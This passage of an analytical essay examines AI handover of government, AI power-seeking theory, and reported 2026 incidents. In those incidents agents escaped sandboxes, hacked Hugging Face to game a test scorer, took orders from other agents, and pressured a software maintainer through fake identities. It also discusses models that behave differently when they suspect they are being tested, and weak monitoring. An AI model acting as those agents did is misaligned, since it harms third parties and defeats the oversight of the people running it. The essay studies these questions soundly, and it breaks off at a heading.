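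In the Parliament of Angels, each citizen has an AI representative. Elected politicians may be corrupt or out of touch, but citizens who vote on every law directly have too little time to study them. Alexander imagines an interest group in California proposing an End Homelessness Act that gives one cent to the homeless and $10 billion to the group. An AI representative would find the hidden clause. It could learn a citizen's politics from her essays, a questionnaire, or the name of a pundit she mostly agrees with. It would then vote as she would if she were wiser and had thousands of hours to negotiate with everyone else's representatives, though she could always override it.

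A problem arises when the representative's vote differs from what she thinks now. Either it has understood the bill better than she has, or it has misunderstood her. She would have to study the bill to find out which, and she delegated the vote to avoid doing that.

The fourth form on Parekh's list is the Night Watchman. In political theory, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else to them. An AI system with that job might make very few decisions. People could run their schools, companies and cities as they liked, but the AI would control the force that backs every law.

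Alexander calls the strongest form "God". In the passage Teslo quotes, he says that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. People might just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The reasoning seems to be that if an AI understood people's interests better than they did and cared about them as much, more detailed instructions could only get in its way. Teslo believes Alexander favours this form, though she isn't certain she has understood him.

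### Would human rulers be safer?

Alexander argues for Kemalist AI because he fears humans who command obedient AI. Tom Davidson examines that fear in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which compares an AI seizing the world with a person using AI to do so.

Davidson finds today's models more patient, honest and selfless than people, and he thinks training explains the difference. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from both. Developers reward AI systems for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can watch them far more closely than a society can watch its members.

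However, an AI system or a person that seizes power is unlikely to be typical. Suppose we score possible rulers by their values, with positive scores being good for humanity. Of 100 possible AI systems, 90 score 8 and the other ten score −10. Of 100 people, 80 score 3 and the other twenty score −5. The average score is 6.2 for the AI systems and 1.4 for the people. But if only those with negative scores would seize power, an AI ruler would score −10 and a human ruler −5. So if AI systems' values vary more than people's, AI systems could be better on average and still produce the worse tyrant.

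Davidson partly accepts this reasoning, but replies that a system with decent values might still seize power because its developers failed to teach it to accept correction. If that failure were equally common among good and bad systems in the example, the average AI ruler would still score 6.2. He expects many human usurpers to be narcissistic and ruthless people, who are also more likely than AI systems to act from revenge or sadism. He allows that a dictator with no rivals and unlimited wealth might have less reason to be cruel. But he thinks a human ruler would be more likely to make an enormous, stupid mistake, unless they took an AI system's advice.

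He concludes that he is leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad. His main doubt is that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for finishing the job, with little training in kindness, and might waste much of the future. Later events have also made it harder to assume that AI systems have good character. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as AFP reports in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

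Even if Davidson is right, he is comparing two disasters, and a handover might instead replace a working democracy, which is much better than a dictatorship. His comparison supports handover only if democracies with obedient AI armies are likely to become dictatorships. Alexander gives a reason to fear this, but neither of them shows how likely it is. AI soldiers that refused unlawful orders from anyone might also reduce the danger without a step as drastic as installing an AI president.

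### Good government and self-government

Ezra Klein offers a thought experiment for judging whether people would be worse off under an AI government that served them well. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his New York Times column, he asks Americans to imagine a red button that would make China the world's supreme power, so far ahead that Americans could barely follow what was happening in science or geopolitics. In return, they would grow richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work, but they could never get control back. Klein thinks the technologists' utopia is a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

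Alexander could reply that China's government doesn't put Americans first, while an aligned AI would put people first. A fair test would therefore suppose that China governed entirely for Americans' benefit. Many people would probably still refuse to press the button, which suggests that they value ruling themselves as well as the services they get.

Teslo appeals to that value. In the happy version of handover, she writes, people are comfortably maintained in a civilisation but no longer decide its direction. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or at what point most of humanity would have consented. She also finds hardly any satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

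Dean Ball expects machines to surpass human intelligence, and he regards the claim that they lack "genuine understanding" as complacent. He still wants humans to keep their leading place in the world, and he appeals to history to defend this. Humans made the morality, law and art that make up civilisation, and he thinks they hold it in trust. He concedes that machines which have read nearly the whole written record are in some sense heirs too. He also argues, more generally, that a citizen does not lose the right to a say because a neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change that.

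This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence alone gives a right to rule. It is weaker against President Claude, because citizens who elected an AI system would be using their standing. Ball would need to add that some kinds of authority should stay with people even if a majority wants to give them away.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an argument of that kind in a post of 25 November 2026, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces at length. He recalls that advocates of autocracy since ancient Greece have promised faster and better decisions than democracy can offer. He doubts the promise, but writes that even if it were true, society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He adds that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

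Amodei's principle clearly rules out the form that Alexander calls God. It is less clear whether it rules out the Parliament of Angels, since citizens could override their representatives. Amodei has proposed that AI could gather citizens' opinions, help them find common ground and suggest compromises, while humans still make the political decisions. An AI system that advises a voter is similar in design to one that votes for her unless she objects, but most people accept the default they are given.

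### The dispute among AI companies

Amodei was replying to an Axios story published earlier that day, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed sources, the story reported that rival executives were resisting a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told Axios that some employees had come to agree that humans will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had advocated human control of AI in many public remarks, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

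Mills also collected Amodei's earlier statements. In February 2026 he told The New York Times that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to humans. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Most of these statements concern particular kinds of work. The passage closest to the subject of government is in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which suggests one possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans.

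The rivals had not named Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in November that he wanted people to have agency over the future, and that if curing cancer meant losing all agency and control, it would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times. Meta's Alexandr Wang, who rejected a "handover" in a post on 22 November, also found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*. Wang believed a future with more human agency was possible, but thought the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams.

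Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He separated governance, which he thinks AI should not take over, from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought automating tasks could save many lives but might also need limits where it put people out of work or let AI systems improve themselves too fast. He accused some unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with his criticism of the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

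Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public, though he wonders what "democratic control" would mean in practice. The public record fits Mowshowitz's reading better, and the denial is compatible with the Axios report, which mainly described what some employees think.

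The distinction between governance and tasks is clear for a single task but less clear as tasks accumulate, as they did for the pump makers, whose boards only ever approved software for purchasing. Anthropic's own work is an example. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that each version of Claude speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September, The Straits Times reports. Amodei wrote that it would probably not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not specify how much autonomy would be too much.

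### Whether opponents have another plan

Mowshowitz complains that most opponents of handover offer no stable alternative. He thinks the alternatives he knows of would either lead to something worse or collapse, except for not building superintelligent AI at all. He suspects that most AI companies know people don't want a handover, have no better idea, and hope someone will work one out later with the help of wiser AI systems.

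As an alternative, the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes that people use AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems, so that aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones and no misaligned system becomes capable enough to endanger the world. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak accepts that the present path leads instead to loss of control. His plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he knows of no good way to set or enforce one.

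Parekh hopes for billions of AI systems working for eight billion people, with no single system in charge. This would spread economic power more widely. But Alexander had already objected that even if everybody owned an equal share of AI workers, an army would still have to take orders from someone. Parekh leaves open who would give those orders.

If Mowshowitz is right, people who reject handover have to oppose building superintelligence, as Anthony Aguirre does. Mowshowitz's charge is also a problem for handoverists. The man who spoke to Teslo accepted handover because he thought superintelligence could no longer be stopped, and accepting the only option left is not choosing it in any strong sense. The choice that mattered would have been the earlier decision to build the AI.

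### Consent, trust and a way back

Nobody has held a vote on that earlier choice, an objection Lovely (2026) raises against Amodei and the whole industry in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. Lovely adds that people would vote against being replaced by machines if asked. Williams likewise describes handover as extremely unpopular with the general public, so for now it would lack majority support.

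Suppose that changed, and 60 percent of a country's voters approved an AI government. The vote would also bind the other 40 percent, and their children. The losers of an ordinary election accept the result partly because they can win the next one, but a permanent handover would take away that chance. If the AI system's authority reached across borders, it would also bind foreigners who never had a vote. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Permanently transferring authority to a benevolent AI government raises the same problem, even though it would not be slavery, and the majority would also be making that choice for other people.

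Voters would also need good grounds for trusting the system. Alexander requires that people determine to their own satisfaction that it is aligned, but they could still be wrong, and Teslo doubts that anyone could determine this at all. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (September 2026) quoted an Anthropic insider who said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to.

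Mills reports that proponents of delegation point to self-driving cars and argue that people should drive less once statistics show the cars are safer. That is sensible for cars, because they make millions of trips, investigators can count the crashes, and a society survives each one. Similar evidence would be harder to gather for an AI that governs, because a country has one government at a time, its citizens disagree about what counts as success, and some mistakes take decades to appear. A good record would also come from years when people could still correct the system, so it could not show how the system would behave once they no longer could.

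Testing would help, though perhaps not enough. In the invented example above, ten of 100 possible AI systems had very bad values. A test that passed all 90 good systems and caught half of the bad ones would leave 95 candidates, five of them bad, so a system that passed would still have about a 5 percent chance of having very bad values. An employer might accept those odds for a new manager because it can dismiss one who turns out badly.

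How easily people could dismiss an AI government depends on the form of handover.

| Form of handover | What people still decide | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Laws and policy | Replacing an army that might treat the attempt as a coup |
| President Claude | Who wins the next election | Voting it out, if soldiers and officials respect the result |
| Parliament of Angels | Any question on which they override their representatives | Enough citizens willing to study laws and vote for themselves |
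| Night Watchman | Most things other than the use of force | The watchman's consent |
| God | Whatever the AI leaves to them | The AI's consent |

Alexander ranks Kemalist AI as the weakest form because humans continue to govern. But it may be harder to undo than an AI presidency in a country with a human army, because whoever controls the army can decide whether any other arrangement ends.

A cautious country could pass a law under which an AI system's authority lapsed every few years unless voters renewed it. For that law to be enforceable, the country would have to keep enough trained officials to take over the ministries again, and someone other than the AI system would have to count the votes and command the army. But Alexander's case for handover began with the danger of letting humans command an army of obedient machines, and a country that kept its army under human command would keep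 that danger.

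## How much power AI systems have been given, and how much they have taken

A law that made an AI government's authority expire every few years would protect people only if the system took no authority beyond what the law gave it. The choice view depends on a similar condition, that AI systems get power only when people grant it. If they can also gain power that nobody granted, people decide only whether to build and deploy them. People granted most of the power that AI systems hold in late 2026, but several systems also took some that summer.

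### Advice, scripts and verdicts

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of what people delegate to a chatbot. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The study comes mostly from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers had Claude models rate the conversations to protect privacy.

In their definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her to put economic needs above nature when she doesn't rank them that way. Or she might know what she thinks but be short of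 time, ask the chatbot to write her public comment, and submit one that misstates her view.

A transcript rarely shows what a user values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The last two figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report a regret.

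The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle, but below 1 percent for software development. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to people's interests, but also that the pattern could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The potential for disempowerment rose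 in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

So far this fits the choice view, since most of these users asked for the verdicts and scripts they got. But the study doesn't measure influence over society. A buyer at a pump company who asked Claude to compare steel prices would fall into the lowest category, because the study treats help with technical tasks as harmless. It also doesn't count lost skills unless people need them to see the world accurately or act on their values. The theory of competitive delegation is mostly about workers like this buyer, whose employers gradually stop needing them, and low rates of situational disempowerment offer little reassurance about that. High rates in relationship advice wouldn't show that Claude had gained influence over society either, unless its advice pushed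 many people in the same direction.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI systems. If those teams win because they work faster, although their output reflects human values less well, situational disempowerment could in their view spread through the economy, even among people who avoid chatbots.

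### Research, shopping and email

Agents are given more direct power, because they carry out tasks instead of only giving advice. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed, without help, research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours. The rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

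The 46 percent figure is the share of tasks given to agents that they completed, not the share of OpenAI's research done by AI. If staff gave agents 100 tasks and kept 300 similar ones for themselves, the agents would complete 46 of 400, or 11.5 percent. The figure could also fall while delegation grew, if staff began to hand over harder work. It also doesn't measure how much authority agents have. An agent that watches a training run and writes a report has much less power than one that is allowed to stop it, but both would count as having completed a task.

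People also delegate personal tasks to AI agents. OpenAI's agent, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, sometimes without being prompted. OpenAI opened it to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

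An agent that can spend someone's money has power. But the number of accounts doesn't show how many people use them, how much the agents spend or how often users overrule them. If ten million agents each bought what their users asked for, shoppers would still be in charge. The company running those agents could gain a good deal of influence over retail if they all slightly favoured one retailer, and individual users probably wouldn't notice. Users can still disconnect their accounts at any time, and most could presumably go back to shopping for themselves.

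### When an AI system would take power

These figures cover only power that people handed over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out the conditions under which an AI system would "go rogue", which he defines as seeking power in ways that people did not intend.

Some conditions concern the system's agency. It must be able to make plans, its behaviour must follow from them, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider plans that involve going rogue. Other conditions concern its motives. It must care at least partly about outcomes in the world, including outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it. Going rogue must also look better to the system than its best alternative, given everything it cares about.

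Carlsmith illustrates this last condition with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live abroad under a new identity. Let p be her chance of success, A the value she places on the money and the life that comes with it, I how much she minds the lying and stealing, F how bad failure would be, and S the value of carrying on with her job. Simplifying a little, she steals if

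p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Suppose that A is 100, I is 30, F is 60 and S is 20. At even odds, the theft is worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 60 = 5, which is less than S, so she keeps her job. She would steal if her chance of success rose above about 62 percent. But if I were 90, even certain success would be worth only 10, so she would stay honest whatever the odds.

An employer can make theft harder to get away with or hire people who hate stealing, and most employers do some of both. When applied to AI, Carlsmith calls the first approach option control and the second motivation control. He thinks writers on AI safety have focused too much on extreme versions, in which developers could contain a system however bad its motives were or could trust it with any amount of power.

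He expects AI systems to meet the conditions on agency and motives by default, or come close, because companies want agents that can run long projects. He is less sure that going rogue would look worthwhile to them. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of his argument, points out that the classic case for AI takeover assumes a system so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways. In the formula, p would then be close to 1, so F would hardly matter. The system could also pick a route it didn't mind taking, which would make I small. Even a slight preference for having more power would then be enough to make going rogue look worthwhile. Without that assumption, whether it looks worthwhile depends on the details of a system's motives and options.

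Mathematical results have not filled this gap. Some writers cite formal results as evidence that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power, but Thorstad challenges those results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

The same conditions apply to milder acts, such as resisting shutdown, gathering extra resources or helping another AI system do either. Takeover remains hypothetical, but AI systems did some of these milder acts in 2026.

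### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, agents got online, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

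At OpenAI's request, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the channel between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, in order to trick it. The agents had already found a way to cheat but treated disqualification by the scorer as a risk. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this cheating, so the attack could not have improved their results.

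The test itself was part of the cause. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel were among these 198. OpenAI had also accidentally rewarded some complicated forms of cheating during earlier training.

Some agents began collecting access and information that their own tasks didn't require, for a group they called a "swarm" or "collective". Others refused to take part. One agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, then continued after another agent sent it the word "GO", which it treated as authorisation. By then, some agents were following orders from other agents that no person had issued.

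Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen early signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what those signs meant. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, after agents in a separate test had used keys the first group left behind to gain control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

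The outside investigation covered only one week, relied on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or check the company's own account. It still provides unusually good evidence about the agents' motives, because they wrote down their reasons before anyone asked for them.

### Other agents that exceeded their instructions

Later the same month, there was another incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer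 refused the code, and AISI found no harm outside the test.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, which was common practice. Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden it. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it look impossible to complete the task within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

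At first AISI could not tell whether the agents had understood that their targets were real. It later replayed the scenario, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the results. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

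In another three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a contractor had misconfigured a test environment, leaving the models connected to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real and showed what it called recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* considers OpenAI's case more alarming than an attack by a model that believed it was in a simulation, because OpenAI's agents knew what they were doing.

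### Accidents or a first step?

People can reasonably describe all this as a series of engineering failures. Developers built the models, gave them extremely hard tests and removed the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. It also found that a monitoring system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hindustan Times reads a September essay by Dario Amodei as all but admitting that the summer's incidents were avoidable. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* includes Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a true rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

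Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is much more worried. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes her as writing that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover that starts with agents taking over the AI company itself. She was struck that agents often helped their peers, or built up the group's abilities, when this did nothing for their own tasks. A commenter on her Planned Obsolescence post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, offers a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so.

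Cotra's percentage is an impression, and the remaining steps could be much harder than the earlier ones. An agent that breaks into a system while nobody is looking has not shown that it could keep its access once people try to remove it. But the commenter's explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because Carlsmith's conditions don't require any love of power, and the Hugging Face agents seem to have met them with very modest aims.

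| Factor | Carlsmith's employee | The Hugging Face agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best permitted option | A job she may quite like | Failing a test they could not pass honestly |
| What success would bring | $10 million and a life on the run | A passing score |
| Inhibition | Dislike of lying and stealing | Strong enough in some agents to make them refuse, too weak in many others |
| Fear of failure | Prison | Apparently low, since some agents ended their own runs to get information for the group |

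This comparison also suggests remedies. Developers can make the permitted option more attractive by rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible, which OpenAI says it now does. They can also train agents to distrust instructions from other agents, and can isolate and monitor agents more closely.

These incidents only partly support the choice view. OpenAI and AISI chose to run their tests under permissive conditions, but nobody chose the attacks. The developers and testers can be to blame without having granted the power that the agents used, just as a farmer who lets an untrained dog loose among sheep is responsible for the damage without having given it permission to bite. The claim that AI systems get only the power people grant them is therefore false as a general rule.

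The agents did not keep the power they took, however. Hugging Face locked them out, AISI ended its tests within an hour of discovering the problem, and OpenAI quarantined the model and paused some of its training. A defender of the choice view can still correctly say that people were able to take the power back, though in OpenAI's case this took longer than it should have.

### Why the risk is low for now

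Later models have behaved better in at least one respect. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment meant to keep an agent in. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The drop suggests that developers can do a lot to change this behaviour.

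Models may also behave well partly because they suspect they are being tested, and they might behave differently when they are sure they aren't. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, which Anthropic thinks makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. In 96 percent of cases in a British government evaluation, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

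A low rate per agent is also less reassuring when there are many agents. If fifty agents each faced one such scenario and acted independently, the chance that at least one would reach outside its sandbox would be 1 − 0.969^50, or about 79 percent. This is only an illustration, because ordinary work seldom offers temptations as strong as those in a test designed to provide them. Agents also don't always act independently. At OpenAI, more than fifty agents posted on the channel within a few hours of the first message.

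In October 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

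In Carlsmith's terms, METR's judgement means that safety currently depends mainly on p, the chance of success, being low. If the employee in his example stays honest mainly because she is a poor hacker, her employer should worry when she takes hacking lessons. AI companies are training their models to be more capable in general, so p will rise unless security improves at least as fast. Better safeguards at one company would not be enough, because OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

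## Whether people can refuse together

A company that stopped building advanced models altogether would run into the same problem, because its rivals would carry on. The choice view therefore requires not only that each firm or country be free to refuse, but that enough of them can refuse at the same time and keep refusing while they watch one another for cheating.

### The case for inevitability

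The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, argue that humanity cannot refuse together. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor.

As part of their evidence, Barnett and colleagues note that inventors often reach the same idea independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost the same telephone. Societies without contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigated farms, street grids, taxes, a hereditary nobility and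 a standing army, much as Spain did. The researchers infer that physics and economics largely fix the order in which people discover technologies, and that discovery comes soon after it becomes possible. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

They also list bans that failed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but its restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread online. In their view, people can do without a technology if it has a good substitute or its benefits come slowly, and AI that can do any job meets neither condition.

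Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor's refusal changes little. If Bell had burned his drawings, Gray would probably have got the patent. But nobody was trying to stop the telephone, so the case doesn't show whether a joint refusal would have worked. The three failed bans are more relevant, but none was an agreement among all the main producers, and in each case people outside the ban could make or obtain the technology.

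Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay a technology, but delay matters more than they acknowledge. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Drago argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. If ten extra years were enough to work out how to keep AI systems under control, a society that got those years would be much better off, even if it ended up with the same machines.

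In *Will humanity choose its future?*, Assadi (2025) argues more carefully, defining an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. On one common account, a band that took up farming could feed more people on the same land, so its neighbours had to move away, accept being outnumbered or start farming too, even if that meant harder work and a worse diet.

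Assadi names three things that could in principle stop such pressure: a world government, strong coordination between many parties, and a strong defensive advantage, which would protect a country from conquest even if it fell behind its rivals. He finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of them. Unlike Barnett and colleagues, he leaves open whether people could achieve any of the three. Most proposals for restraining AI rely on coordination, because no world government is in sight and nobody knows whether advanced AI will favour defenders or attackers.

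### Technologies that people held back

People have tried to restrain some technologies, with varying success. The reasons these attempts succeeded or failed are more useful than the number of cases, because only some of those reasons apply to AI.

| Technology | Outcome | What helped or hindered restraint | Does advanced AI share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No confirmed birth of a cloned person | Little to gain for decades, and widespread disgust | No, AI pays off quickly |
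| Nuclear power | Growth stalled in the United States | Coal, gas and dams also make electricity | Partly, since narrower AI tools can do some of the same work |
| CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer | Almost entirely phased out | Few manufacturers and affordable substitutes | Few chipmakers, but no full substitute |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them | Scarce materials, large plants and inspections | Largely, while training needs huge data centres |
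| Strong encryption | Spread worldwide | Anyone could copy the software | Yes, once a trained model gets out |

Barnett and colleagues count nuclear weapons as a failure of restraint because many countries built and stockpiled them. But dozens of other countries could probably have built them and didn't, and South Africa dismantled its own. Restraint limited their spread, even though the states that relied on them most never gave them up. A similar result for AI might leave a few governments with superintelligence, so humanity as a whole would hardly have refused it.

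Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sees a reason for restraint with superintelligence that does not apply to nuclear weapons. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he says a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on its owner, and a president could not easily use one to become a dictator at home. Superintelligence could turn on its owner or help a president become a dictator, so even the leading country has a selfish reason to hold back. But holding back on AI would also mean giving up revenue from data centres, whereas nuclear warheads earn nothing.

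### When waiting is the better move

Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the incentives may be less destructive than in the two-firm game, where each firm did better by delegating, no matter what its rival did. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. He supposes that the risk of extinction is 50 percent if only your country rushes, 60 percent if only the rival does, and 10 percent if neither does.

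To turn these risks into payoffs, suppose your government values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared order at 70 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, the risk of extinction is 55 percent and each is equally likely to win.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| **You rush** | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.45 × 70 = 31.5 |

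A government does best to do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is to rush or to wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. A country that trusts its rival to wait would rather wait too, so nobody has to threaten it with punishment to stop it from rushing. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can therefore be self-fulfilling, because a country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too, which gives the rival a reason to do the same.

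But the result depends on what each government believes. If your government thinks that rushing alone carries a risk below 37 percent, rushing is worth more than 63, and it will rush even against a rival that waits. Bitter rivalry has a similar effect. If your government considers a world led by its rival as bad as extinction, and a shared order worth only 50, waiting together is worth 45 and rushing alone is still worth 50. Trust can therefore solve the problem only if both sides fear the outcome enough. Carlsmith accepts that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever others do.

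### A verified agreement

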